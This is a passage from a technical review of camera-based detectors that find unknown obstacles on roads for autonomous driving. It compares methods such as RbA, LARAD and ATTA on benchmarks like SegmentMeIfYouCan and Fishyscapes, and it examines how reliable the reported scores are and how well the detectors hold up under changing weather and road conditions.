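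RbA works without stand-in unknowns, but it can also use them to push the class scores down on unfamiliar objects. Three related detectors rely on stand-ins from the start:

- *Mask2Anomaly* trains the network to keep the masks of known objects and of stand-ins apart. Its anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class score at the pixel.
- *EAM* trains all masks to avoid the stand-ins, and combines scores for whole regions with scores for single pixels.
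- *UNO* extends EAM with an additional query that learns to find the stand-ins themselves. It combines the score for "none of the known classes" with the score for this learned "unknown" category.

All of these detectors depend on how Mask2Former divides up the image, so engineers cannot simply add them to another kind of network. They can also miss an object if a query includes it in the mask of a known region, such as when a flat piece of debris is included in the road mask.

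*Maskomaly* depends on one particular trained network but needs no retraining. It calculates its score from two maps. The first starts at 1 everywhere and falls wherever a query confidently recognises a known class. The second rises wherever query 49, 31, 83 or 32 is active (Yan and Elger, 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*). The final score weights the first map at 60% and the second at 40%.

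Mask2Former's query 49 became sensitive to unusual objects by chance during training, not by design, and Maskomaly selected such queries by their results on validation images. If the network were trained again from different random weights, other queries would probably become sensitive instead, and finding them would again require labelled examples. Yan and Elger's detector relies on a similar coincidence. They found that the 20th query always covers the road, so they fill in the outline of its mask and treat any gaps as possible obstacles. A pretrained image-and-text model then checks each gap for known objects.

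### Adding a detector to a frozen network

Retraining a network on stand-ins can make it worse at its main task. The usual measure for that task is mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over the known classes. In tests by Blum and colleagues, the void classifier reduced mIoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4%. Outlier exposure reduces mIoU less. Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 1.6 points for Maximized Entropy and 2.5 for RbA, although the *RbA* paper reports no effect on known classes. Even a small loss is hard to justify because a vehicle encounters known objects all the time and unseen ones very rarely.

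Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, avoid the loss by freezing the segmentation network, which in their case uses DINOv2 features. They then train a small additional module on street scenes with pasted stand-ins. For each pixel, the module estimates how well the features fit the stand-ins ($p_{\text{out}}$) and how well they fit ordinary street scenes ($p_{\text{in}}$). The anomaly score combines both estimates with the highest raw score from the frozen network:

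$$\text{LLR} = \log p_{\text{out}} - \log p_{\text{in}} - \max_k z_k$$

Suppose the module's log ratio, $\log p_{\text{out}} - \log p_{\text{in}}$, is 3 for the chair and −3 for the clear car. Subtracting their highest raw scores, 4 and 8, gives combined scores of −1 for the chair and −11 for the car. The combined score separates them by 10 points, compared with 4 for max logit alone.

Using a ratio also avoids the problem that density depends on the encoding, because stretching the feature space changes $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ by the same factor, which cancels out. Nayal and colleagues give a practical reason too: density models trained on one image collection sometimes give *higher* likelihoods to images from another. But computing the ratio requires a distribution for unknown objects, and the only one available comes from the stand-ins.

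The version with an ordinary classifier is a likelihood ratio only in a loose sense. Its derivation starts with the log probability of the top class, then drops the softmax normalisation because it does not affect which class has the maximum. This is true within a pixel, but the normalisation differs between pixels. The chair and the car have almost the same log probabilities, −0.17 and −0.003, but their raw scores are 4 and 8. Dropping the normalisation may well improve detection, because it restores the information softmax discards, but the result is no longer the theoretically recommended ratio.

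Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, also freeze the segmentation network but question the use of objects cut from COCO as training examples. These objects differ from a Cityscapes street in texture and lighting, so a detector may learn to flag an unfamiliar look instead of an object that does not belong on the road. To prevent this, Mu and colleagues move background objects from Cityscapes itself into the lane. People discard implausible results, such as floating objects or ones with the wrong perspective. LARAD trains on the resulting set of more than 6,000 images, Logic-6K, together with conventional synthetic scenes.

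LARAD's added branch starts from a map of where the frozen network has low confidence, calculated in the same way as max softmax. It marks every patch with a score above 0.1 as suspicious. A new set of queries draws information only from these patches, and another component relates each patch to its neighbours so that the branch can use the scene's layout. The branch outputs a mask of the anomalous object.

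If the frozen network confidently labels a small crate as road, the patch stays below the filter's 0.1 threshold and the new queries cannot attend to it directly. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that LARAD is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles, and attribute this to its reliance on layout. Training on objects that have been moved within Cityscapes may also make a detector better at finding misplaced objects without making it better at finding unfamiliar ones. A rubbish bin in the lane is an obstacle, but the network has seen bins beside the road throughout training. The moved objects could also still have cut edges that reveal they were moved.

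### Extra data, retraining and running time

The table shows what the main detectors require. The times come from Chan and colleagues, who ran each detector on the RoadAnomaly21 images using the same older graphics card, an Nvidia Quadro P6000. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Detector | Stand-in unknowns | Segmentation network | Passes through it | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | None | Unchanged | 1 | 1.17 |
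| ODIN | None | Unchanged | 2, plus a gradient calculation | 16.74 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | Trained with dropout | About 10 | 19.68 |
| Ensemble | None | Several trained separately | 1 per network | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | Unchanged | 1 | 63.60 |
| Learned embedding density | None | Unchanged, density model added | 1 | 10.66 |
| Image resynthesis | None | Unchanged, two networks added | 1 | 1.43 |
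| SynBoost | Void regions | Unchanged, two networks added | 1 | 2.09 |
| Void classifier | Void regions | Retrained | 1 | 2.02 |
| Maximized Entropy | COCO | Retrained | 1 | 1.07 |
| RbA | Optional | Mask2Former, retrained if stand-ins are used | 1 | – |
| Likelihood ratio (Nayal and colleagues) | Pasted objects | Unchanged, small module added | 1 | – |
| LARAD | Moved and pasted objects | Unchanged, branch added | 1 | – |

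Outlier exposure requires work before deployment but adds almost nothing to the running time, because Maximized Entropy still needs only one pass. Image resynthesis took only slightly longer than max softmax in these tests, although Shoeb and colleagues call slow running a key disadvantage of reconstruction. Image resynthesis used a lighter segmentation network, so the times are only a rough guide. The main concern with the mask-based detectors is network size. RbA, EAM and UNO use a network with about 200 million parameters in its image-processing part alone, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

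## How well do camera-based detectors score, and what raised the scores?

In 2019, the best detector on the real road scenes of Fishyscapes had an AuPRC of 34 out of 100. By 2026, the best published values were above 93 on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan and on the two main Fishyscapes datasets. Training on stand-ins for unknown objects explains much of the rise. The leading detectors now score so closely that their ranking depends on the measure, the dataset and, to some extent, luck.

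### The first results, 2019 to 2021

Blum and colleagues compared eleven anomaly scores when they introduced Fishyscapes. On the benchmark's Lost and Found images, max softmax had an AuPRC of 1.8, where random scores would give 0.3. The best detector, a network that predicts a distribution over the class probabilities, reached 34.3, but its FPR95 was 47.4%. On Fishyscapes Static, which uses pasted objects, max softmax reached 12.9 and the best detector, a version of learned embedding density, reached 62.1. The same detector scored only 4.3 on Lost and Found.

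Early results on Fishyscapes Web were a reason for caution about scores on pasted objects. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues collected new objects and made the pasting more realistic. The same embedding density detector's score fell from 78.9 to 41.9, while the void classifier's rose slightly, from 52.9 to 56.8. They took the drop as a sign that embedding methods are sensitive to visual appearance, and concluded that no detector was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

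Two years later, Chan and colleagues published the first results for SegmentMeIfYouCan. Max softmax had an AuPRC of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 15.7 on RoadObstacle21. SynBoost, which redraws the scene, reached 56.4 and 70.3. Maximized Entropy, which trains on COCO images as stand-ins for unknown objects, scored highest, with 85.5 and 85.1.

Maximized Entropy still missed many objects despite an AuPRC of 85. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, it missed 115 of the 262 components in RoadAnomaly21 and raised 421 false alarms, or about four per image. On RoadObstacle21, it missed 177 of 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms, or about one for every two images.

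### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

The table shows part of the RoadObstacle21 ranking that Shoeb and colleagues published in 2025. The PPV column gives the mean precision of the predicted components.

| Detector | AuPRC | FPR95 | Mean F1 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12 | 0.08% | 57.44 | 59.08 |
| Likelihood ratio for pixels | 94.38 | 0.10% | 43.30 | 41.20 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22 | 0.20% | 68.15 | 75.42 |
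| UNO | 93.19 | 0.16% | 77.65 | 72.17 |
| EAM | 92.87 | 0.52% | 75.58 | 76.50 |
| Likelihood ratio for segments | 92.00 | 0.20% | 78.40 | 81.90 |
| Maximized Entropy | 85.07 | 0.75% | 48.51 | 62.64 |
| Max softmax | 15.72 | 16.60% | 6.25 | 15.93 |

RbA has the highest AuPRC but is 21 points behind the segment-based likelihood ratio in mean F1. The pixel-based likelihood ratio ranks second of the review's 25 entries by AuPRC but only thirteenth by mean F1. It covers the obstacles reasonably well, but its mean F1 is probably lower because many of its predicted patches lie mostly on bare road, which gives it a low PPV. If these patches are small, they hardly affect AuPRC.

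The next table gives the highest AuPRC on each dataset in the comparison that Mu and colleagues published in 2026 alongside their own detector, LARAD.

| Dataset | Labels | Best detector | AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | Withheld | LARAD | 96.59 | 2.51% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Withheld | MultiShiftSeg | 95.29 | 0.07% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Public | PixOOD | 93.55 | 0.54% |
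| Fishyscapes Static | Public | LARAD | 97.97 | 0.04% |

The Fishyscapes rows appear to come from the public validation set, because their values for older detectors match those Yan and Elger report for that set. The set has 100 images from Lost and Found and only 30 from Static.

Pixel-level scores on the two hidden test sets have nearly stopped improving. MultiShiftSeg, a 2024 detector built for several kinds of distribution shift, scores 0.17 points above the 2025 review's figure for RbA. On RoadAnomaly21, LARAD scores 0.26 points above UNO, also from 2024, but UNO has the lower FPR95 (1.98%). Shoeb and colleagues call the existing benchmarks saturated. That is fair for AuPRC, but the best mean F1 on RoadObstacle21 is 78.40, which leaves room for improvement. Mu and colleagues report no component scores for LARAD, so it is unclear whether it improves component-level detection.

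### How much stand-in unknowns contribute

The six detectors with the highest AuPRC in the review's obstacle ranking all trained on stand-in unknowns. They also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how much the stand-ins contributed. The RbA results are more informative because its developers tested it with and without stand-ins. The RoadObstacle21 figures below are from Shoeb and colleagues, and the others are from Yan and Elger. RoadAnomaly is the predecessor of RoadAnomaly21.

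| Test set | AuPRC without stand-ins | AuPRC with stand-ins | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 87.85 | 95.12 | 3.33% | 0.08% |
| RoadAnomaly | 78.45 | 85.42 | 11.83% | 6.92% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 60.96 | 70.81 | 10.63% | 6.30% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 59.14 | 75.47 | 17.71% | 3.51% |

On RoadObstacle21, the drop in FPR95 matters more than the 7-point gain in AuPRC. In a typical image with 810,000 road pixels, RbA set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels would wrongly flag about 27,000 road pixels without stand-ins and about 650 with stand-ins.

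AuPRC rises most on Fishyscapes Static, by 16 points. The unseen objects in that dataset are cut-outs pasted into street images, and many stand-ins are made the same way. Shoeb and colleagues left the dataset out of their review for that reason. Some of the 16-point gain probably comes from detectors learning to spot pasted objects. The gains of 7 to 10 points on real photographs are better evidence that stand-ins help detectors find objects on a road.

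The RoadObstacle21 comparison may not be fully controlled. Mu and colleagues list RbA with an AuPRC of 91.80 and an FPR95 of 0.50%, so the benchmark has probably received more than one version of RbA. If the version that scored 91.80 uses the same network as the one trained without stand-ins, the stand-ins added 4 points rather than 7, and a larger network added the rest.

Shoeb and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained a network on a DINOv2 encoder and used the entropy of its output as the anomaly score. On RoadObstacle21, training it further on COCO stand-ins with the Maximized Entropy loss raised AuPRC from 42.73 to 81.51 and mean F1 from 15.04 to 38.92. On the cleaned Lost and Found, AuPRC rose from 36.87 to 85.42 and mean F1 from 30.37 to 58.80. The encoder and the anomaly score stayed the same, so the extra training accounts for nearly all of the difference. The gain is much larger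 than for RbA, presumably because entropy is a poor score without the extra training.

The choice of stand-ins also affects the score. LARAD had an AuPRC of 89.38 on RoadAnomaly when its only stand-ins were objects from COCO. Adding a second set of road anomalies raised it to 92.08, and adding objects moved within Cityscapes raised it to 94.13. By comparison, removing any one of three parts of LARAD's architecture lowered the score by 0.8 to 2.7 points.

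Training on stand-ins does not guarantee a good result. PEBAL trains on them and reaches 92.08 on Fishyscapes Static, but its AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 is 4.98, well below that of max softmax. A detector can also score well without stand-ins. PixOOD does not use them and reaches 88.90 on RoadObstacle21, higher than Maximized Entropy, which does.

### What masks and stronger backbones add

Four of the six leading detectors in the review's obstacle ranking are built on Mask2Former, which classifies whole regions. Even without stand-ins, RbA reaches an AuPRC of 87.85, slightly above that of Maximized Entropy. This is a large improvement over the early confidence scores, but it reflects a new architecture, a new anomaly score and a larger network, and the published results do not separate their effects.

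Scoring whole regions seems to help component scores most. Of the two likelihood-ratio detectors, both trained on stand-ins, the one that scores segments has a slightly lower AuPRC than the one that scores pixels (92.00 against 94.38) but a far higher mean F1 (78.40 against 43.30). Scoring segments may not explain all of the F1 gain, because the two detectors also use different features and the segment version assumes that the road's location is known. UNO and EAM, which also score whole regions, come next in mean F1. RbA uses masks but adds up their contributions separately at each pixel, which may be why it does worse on components.

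The *backbone* is the part of a network that turns the image into features. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) tested two sizes of the same backbone, InternImage, with no training on anomalies. The larger version raised AuPRC on RoadAnomaly from 37.30 to 50.02, but its FPR95 was still 61.55%, so a strong backbone is not enough on its own.

A newer backbone has a less consistent effect when the detector trains on stand-ins. Maximized Entropy with DINOv2 scores higher than the original on the cleaned Lost and Found (85.42 versus 77.90) but lower on RoadObstacle21 (81.51 versus 85.07). The DINOv2 version lacks the original's meta classifier, so this comparison is not exact either.

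*OoDDINO* (2025) adds a large pretrained object detector to an existing anomaly detector called RPL. It reports that this raised AuPRC from 70.61 to 93.12 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and from 92.46 to 95.26 on Fishyscapes Static. On RoadAnomaly21, however, Mu and colleagues list OoDDINO at 85.60, about what Maximized Entropy scored in 2021.

Of the three causes, the evidence is strongest for stand-in unknowns, because some of the comparisons change little else. Larger backbones clearly help detectors that have had no anomaly training. The evidence for masks comes mainly from comparisons between detectors that also differ in other ways.

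### Rankings on different datasets

Shoeb and colleagues rank sixteen detectors on RoadObstacle21 and the cleaned version of Lost and Found, two datasets of real photographs of objects placed on roads. RbA ranks first on RoadObstacle21, with an FPR95 of 0.08%, but seventh on Lost and Found, with an FPR95 of 22.57%. On Lost and Found, PixOOD has the best AuPRC, the segment-based likelihood ratio has the best mean F1, and the pixel-based likelihood ratio has the best FPR95.

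Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of detectors, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the detectors come in the same order on both datasets, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For the sixteen detectors ranked by AuPRC, the squared rank differences add up to 134, which gives a correlation of 0.80. The same nine detectors fill the top nine places on both datasets, but in very different orders. Among those nine, the squared differences add up to 102 and the correlation is only 0.15.

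A detector's results can differ sharply even between two collections of web photographs. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, PixOOD has the best AuPRC on RoadAnomaly (96.39) but is tenth of eleven on RoadAnomaly21 (68.88), with an FPR95 of 54.33%, even though about a third of RoadAnomaly21's images come from RoadAnomaly. An older version of PixOOD may explain part of the gap, since PixOOD's RoadObstacle21 score in the same table is identical to the one in the 2025 review. But only RoadAnomaly's labels are public, so developers can adjust a detector to it much more easily.

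### Different figures for the same detector

A detector's reported score can also change from paper to paper. In 2021, Chan and colleagues gave Maximized Entropy a mean F1 of 54.2 on RoadObstacle21, but the review by Shoeb and colleagues gives 48.51, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives 48.5. The 2021 paper and the review agree on the detector's average sIoU and PPV, so the predictions were almost certainly the same and only the calculation of mean F1 differed. The discrepancy affects how much RbA seems to improve on Maximized Entropy. RbA's mean F1 of 57.44 is about 9 points above the review's figure, which is the appropriate comparison, but only about 3 points above the 2021 figure.

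For RbA, He and colleagues report a mean F1 of 60.9 on RoadObstacle21. On RoadAnomaly, RbA's AuPRC is 90.28 in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* and 85.42 in the papers by Mu and colleagues and by Yan and Elger. These discrepancies of 3 to 5 points are many times larger than the gaps between the leading detectors.

A paper's claim to the best score may also depend on which competitors it includes. Yan and Elger report 75.01 as the highest AuPRC on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but their table omits OoDDINO, which had a reported score of 93.12 a year earlier. Their result is still notable because their detector needs no retraining, unlike most of those it beats.

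Some papers report results on the small public samples of SegmentMeIfYouCan instead of the hidden test sets. The table compares AuPRC on these samples, as reported by Yan and Elger, with AuPRC on the full test sets. The test figures for DenseHybrid and PEBAL are from He and colleagues, and the other test figures are from Chan and colleagues.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21, 10 images | RoadAnomaly21, 100 images | RoadObstacle21, 30 images | RoadObstacle21, 327 images |
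|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 40.4 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| SynBoost | 68.8 | 56.4 | 81.4 | 70.3 |
| DenseHybrid | 61.1 | 78.0 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Maximized Entropy | 80.1 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| PEBAL | 53.1 | 49.1 | 10.5 | 5.0 |

SynBoost scores 8 points higher than DenseHybrid on the 10 images but 22 points lower on the full test set. The obstacle sample is easier than the obstacle test set for all five detectors, so comparing one detector's sample score with another's test score will usually make the first detector look too good.

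He et al. report an AuPRC of 95.1 on RoadAnomaly21 for their own detector, 6.4 points above Mask2Anomaly. However, they state that they had labels only for the public samples, and their figure for Mask2Anomaly is identical to its score on the hidden test set. They therefore probably scored their detector on the 10 public images and compared it with Mask2Anomaly's result on the 100 hidden ones. In the same table, ODIN scores 91.5, up from 33.1 in 2021. A newer segmentation network accounts for some of that increase, but the easier public images may also account for some.

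### How far to trust small differences

Even the full test sets are small. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the 262 components in RoadAnomaly21. If the components were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be

$$80\% \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{262}} \approx 80\% \pm 4.8 \text{ points}$$

Results for components in the same image are correlated, because a detector that misses one sheep in a photograph will often miss the next. With an average of 2.6 components per image and an assumed correlation of 0.5 within an image, the interval widens to about ±6.5 points. For a 10-image sample with a similar number of objects per image, it would be at least ±15 points.

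Two detectors tested on the same images share much of this uncertainty, so a comparison between them is more precise than either score alone. The comparison depends only on the components that one detector finds and the other misses. If there are 30 such components, one detector must find about 11 more of them than the other, a lead of 4 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

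AuPRC is calculated from millions of pixels, which makes it look more precise than it is. Neighbouring pixels on one object tend to have similar scores, and large objects affect the result more than small ones. Unseen objects fill an average of 13.83% of each RoadAnomaly21 image and as much as 40% of one image. If all images were the same size, the object in that image would contain 2.9% of all unseen-object pixels. A detector that missed it completely would lose between 2 and 3 points of AuPRC, about ten times LARAD's lead over UNO. None of the comparisons cited here gives confidence intervals.

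Repeated submissions are another problem, because developers have tested detectors on the same 100 and 327 images since 2021 and papers tend to present the versions that scored best. If 25 equally good detectors each had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer would appear about 2 points better than it was. Chan and colleagues warned from the start that withholding the labels does not stop researchers from gradually fitting their methods to the benchmark.

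This selection effect cannot explain the main improvements. In the first set of results, before anyone had a leaderboard to tune against, Maximized Entropy scored 57 points higher than max softmax on one track and 69 points higher on the other. RbA also scored better with stand-in unknowns than without them on all four datasets that have scores for both versions. But a lead of a few tenths of a point on one track is not a reason to choose one detector over another.

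## Can detectors tell a new object from an unfamiliar road, season or camera?

Many anomaly scores measure how far a pixel lies from the training data. If no training image shows wet cobbles or a lost suitcase, pixels on either one lie far from that data. The distance alone cannot distinguish a new object from a familiar surface that looks different.

Roads have far more pixels than the objects lying on them, so even occasional confusion ruins precision. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles make up 0.31% of the scored pixels. Suppose a detector separates obstacles from road perfectly in nine images out of ten, but in the tenth the whole road scores higher than any obstacle. Any threshold low enough to flag an obstacle then flags that entire road too, and precision is at most

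$$\frac{0.0031}{0.0031 + 0.1 \times 0.9969} \approx 3\%$$

AuPRC cannot exceed 3 out of 100 either, although the detector works in 90% of the images.

### The same detector on different datasets

Learned embedding density, which flags rare features, has an AuPRC of 61.7 on the cleaned Lost and Found and 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. Random scores would give about 0.8 and 0.3. Both evaluations cover only the road, and objects fill about the same share of the image in each dataset. But Lost and Found matches Cityscapes in camera, lighting and region, while RoadObstacle21 has many kinds of road surface. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of detectors based on Cityscapes statistics to this variety of surfaces.

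PEBAL shows a similar collapse, from 92.08 on the public Fishyscapes Static images, which use Cityscapes streets, to 4.98 on RoadObstacle21.

Neither comparison isolates domain shift, because the objects differ too. In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) ran a more controlled test. They added random smog, colour shifts and blur to the 30 public Fishyscapes Static images while keeping the streets and objects the same.

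| Detector | AuPRC, original | AuPRC, altered | FPR95, original | FPR95, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 19.09 | 10.52 | 23.99% | 100% |
| Max logit | 38.64 | 23.60 | 18.26% | 89.94% |
| Maximized Entropy | 72.91 | 52.31 | 13.57% | 100% |
| PEBAL | 92.08 | 57.02 | 1.52% | 97.17% |

Smog and blur also make the objects harder to see, which probably explains part of the loss. Even so, a detector with an FPR95 near 100% would have to flag nearly the whole scene to catch 95% of the object pixels. PEBAL had almost no false alarms on the original images, so a low FPR95 on familiar streets is poor evidence of how a detector will behave in bad weather.

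### Cracks, reflections, night and snow

Chan and colleagues warn that cracks, leaves, gravel and wet asphalt can cause false alarms. They also scored their detectors separately on each type of scene, and the table gives the AuPRC of four of those detectors.

| Scene | Images | Mahalanobis distance | Road inpainting | SynBoost | Maximized Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 84.7 | 93.5 | 81.2 | 94.8 |
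| Bricks | 39 | 83.6 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| Gravel | 33 | 65.8 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 46.7 | 77.0 | 89.3 | 96.9 |
| Motorway | 30 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 53.8 | 64.3 |
| Cracked road, surrounded by snow | 40 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 77.1 |
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 | 13.9 | 29.4 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| **All of the above** | 327 | 20.9 | 52.6 | 70.3 | 85.1 |
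| Night (excluded) | – | 14.2 | 51.2 | 14.5 | 41.0 |
| Snowstorm (excluded) | – | 21.2 | 55.3 | 46.4 | 30.5 |

Sun reflections are a serious problem for all four detectors, and cracks for most of them. Gravel and leaves are less of a problem than the warning suggests, at least for Maximized Entropy, which does better on both than on plain grey asphalt. The obstacles also vary between scenes, so the road surface may not explain all the differences in performance.

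The Mahalanobis column illustrates why one threshold for all roads is hard to find. Its seven AuPRC values average about 52 when weighted by the number of images, but its AuPRC on the combined images is only 20.9. The method often ranks obstacles above the road within one type of scene, but it can score ordinary road in one scene higher than an obstacle in another. Maximized Entropy does not have this problem, with an average of about 79 and a combined score of 85.1.

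The bottom two rows cover the 85 images that Chan and colleagues excluded from their main experiments. Maximized Entropy leads on the main set, but road inpainting beats it at night and in snowstorms. The main ranking is therefore a poor guide to which detector works best at night. The main set's seven scene types already account for its 327 images, which suggests it contains no separate night scenes, even though the benchmark's overview lists night among its conditions.

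### Adapting to each image

One remedy is to adjust the network while it is in use. *Test-time adaptation* updates a trained network using the unlabelled images it receives. Standard methods often assume that every test image comes from unfamiliar conditions, so they can do harm on familiar streets. Many also push the network towards confident predictions everywhere, which lowers the anomaly scores of unseen objects. Gao and colleagues designed ATTA, short for anomaly-aware test-time adaptation, to avoid both problems. It works in four steps:

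1. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using a mean and variance stored during training. ATTA computes the same statistics for the new image and converts their distance from the stored ones into a probability $p$ that the domain has shifted.
2. It mixes the two means in proportion to $p$, and does the same with the variances:

$$\hat{\mu} = p \, \mu_{\text{image}} + (1 - p) \, \mu_{\text{training}}$$

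3. It fits two bell curves to the anomaly scores in the image. The lower curve stands for known objects and the upper one for unseen objects, which lets ATTA turn each score into a probability.
4. It treats pixels with a probability below 0.3 or above 0.6 as if they had labels, and uses them to update the last part of the network once. The next image starts again from the original weights.

If the stored mean is 2, the image's mean is 6 and $p$ is 0.75, the layer uses a mean of 5. On a familiar street, $p$ is close to 0 and the layer barely changes.

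ATTA raised PEBAL's AuPRC on the altered Fishyscapes images from 57.02 to 87.14 and cut its FPR95 from 97.17% to 2.94%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the same altered images. RoadAnomaly is a fairer test, and AuPRC there rose from 45.10 to 59.05. The largest improvement is on RoadObstacle21, where Shoeb and colleagues list PEBAL at 4.98 and ATTA at 76.26.

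Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting for appearance. On RoadAnomaly, the first two steps alone raised AuPRC to 55.81, while the last two alone raised it to only 48.11. This suggests that PEBAL had learned to separate objects from road reasonably well, but unfamiliar conditions were obscuring the difference.

The third step always fits an upper curve, even if the image contains no unseen object, so the curve could be fitted to a shadow or a wet patch instead. These benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this weakness, but it could matter a great deal because nearly all real driving is on roads without unseen objects. ATTA also nearly doubles the running time, according to Shoeb and colleagues.

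### Training on new objects and new conditions together

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, tackled the problem during training instead. They found that the two usual kinds of training work against each other. *Domain generalization* teaches a network to label known classes correctly in new conditions, often by altering the colours and sharpness of its training images. Networks trained this way tended to miss unseen objects. Detectors trained on stand-in unknowns gave high anomaly scores to known objects that merely looked different, such as a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unusual clothes.

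Simply combining domain generalization with stand-ins is not enough, because domain generalization mostly changes the whole image, while stand-ins change single objects. A network trained on both can learn to treat a change across the image as harmless and a change confined to one object as an anomaly. It would then still flag the unusually coloured car.

Their solution is to generate training images in which known objects change their look and a new object appears at the same time:

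1. They take the label map of a Cityscapes image and paste in the outline of an object that Cityscapes lacks.
2. An image generator, ControlNet, paints a complete new picture from this map. A text prompt names one of 100 cities, the weather, day or night, and the object on the road.
3. Software discards failures. A general segmentation network checks whether the new object fills its outline, and another network checks that it has not turned into something familiar, such as a car.

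The generator creates the street and the new object in one pass, so their lighting and style match. A detector cannot find the object just by looking for a mismatch with the background, as it might with a pasted cut-out.

The training loss compares anomaly scores with each other instead of pushing each towards a fixed value. For an unseen-object pixel with score $u_{\text{new}}$ and a known pixel with score $u_{\text{known}}$, the penalty is

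$$\max\left(\lambda - (u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{known}}),\ 0\right)$$

In one version, the required gap $\lambda$ is 10 for known pixels in original images and 5 in generated ones. If a crate scores 7 and a car in a generated snow image scores 4, the gap is 3 and the penalty is 2. Another term penalises a known pixel for scoring higher in the generated image than in the original. This term teaches the detector to ignore snow on a car.

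Training has two stages. The first freezes the segmentation network and trains only the function that computes the anomaly score. The second also adjusts the network's features, and skips the pixels with the largest errors because the generated image may not match its label there.

The most direct test uses ACDC-POC, which has 200 real street scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness with generated objects added. The test measures how well a model detects unseen objects and how well it labels known classes (mIoU). The first four rows use the DeepLabv3+ network and the last two use Mask2Former.

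| Training | AuPRC | FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.92 | 55.50% | 46.89 |
| Domain generalization by altering images | 2.09 | 72.79% | 48.60 |
| RPL (stand-in unknowns) | 77.84 | 1.20% | 46.35 |
| *Generalize or Detect?* | 82.41 | 1.01% | 54.12 |
| Mask2Anomaly (stand-in unknowns) | 73.77 | 3.60% | 47.32 |
| *Generalize or Detect?* | 90.42 | 0.46% | 51.75 |

The new method beats RPL and Mask2Anomaly on all three measures, but the test objects come from an image generator, which may favour a detector trained on generated pictures. On real photographs, the gain over RPL is about as large, but the gain over Mask2Anomaly is much smaller. Compared with RPL, AuPRC rises from 83.49 to 88.06 on RoadAnomaly21 and from 85.93 to 90.71 on RoadObstacle21. The version compared with Mask2Anomaly, which other papers list as MultiShiftSeg, raises AuPRC from 88.70 to 91.92 on RoadAnomaly21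 and from 93.30 to 95.29 on RoadObstacle21.

Component scores improve less consistently. Compared with RPL, mean F1 rises from 30.16 to 37.83 on RoadAnomaly21 but only from 56.69 to 58.02 on RoadObstacle21. Compared with Mask2Anomaly, mean F1 barely changes on RoadAnomaly21 (48.60 to 48.74) and falls slightly on RoadObstacle21 (69.80 to 68.70).

On RoadAnomaly, detection improved when the training images included changed conditions as well as new objects. Images with only new objects gave an AuPRC of 83.66. Adding separate images with changed conditions raised it to 87.64, and generating both changes in one pass raised it to 90.17. But the benefit depends on the training method. When Gao and colleagues used the generated images with RPL's own training method, AuPRC on the small RoadAnomaly21 sample fell from 88.55 to 83.50.

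The generator often fails on distant scenes, small objects and text, so the detector gets few good examples of the distant debris that a fast vehicle most needs to find. Darkness also remains difficult. On the night images of ACDC-POC, the DeepLabv3+ version reaches an mIoU of 35.4, compared with RPL's 24.4, but still mislabels much of the scene.

### Scoring both abilities in one challenge

The BRAVO Challenge tested whether one network can handle both new objects and unfamiliar conditions. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with six parts. Two use real images, one from SegmentMeIfYouCan and the other from ACDC, which shows fog, night, rain and snow. The other four use Cityscapes images altered to add raindrops on the lens, light flares, new objects, or random backgrounds in place of road and sidewalk.

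Each network submits a class and a confidence for every pixel. The *semantic* score combines correct labels with how well the confidence predicts errors. The *OOD* score measures whether confidence is low on unseen objects. The BRAVO Index is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{BRAVO} = \frac{2 \times \text{semantic} \times \text{OOD}}{\text{semantic} + \text{OOD}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. One entry scored 66.3 and 22.5, so its index is 33.6, while an ordinary average would be 44.4.

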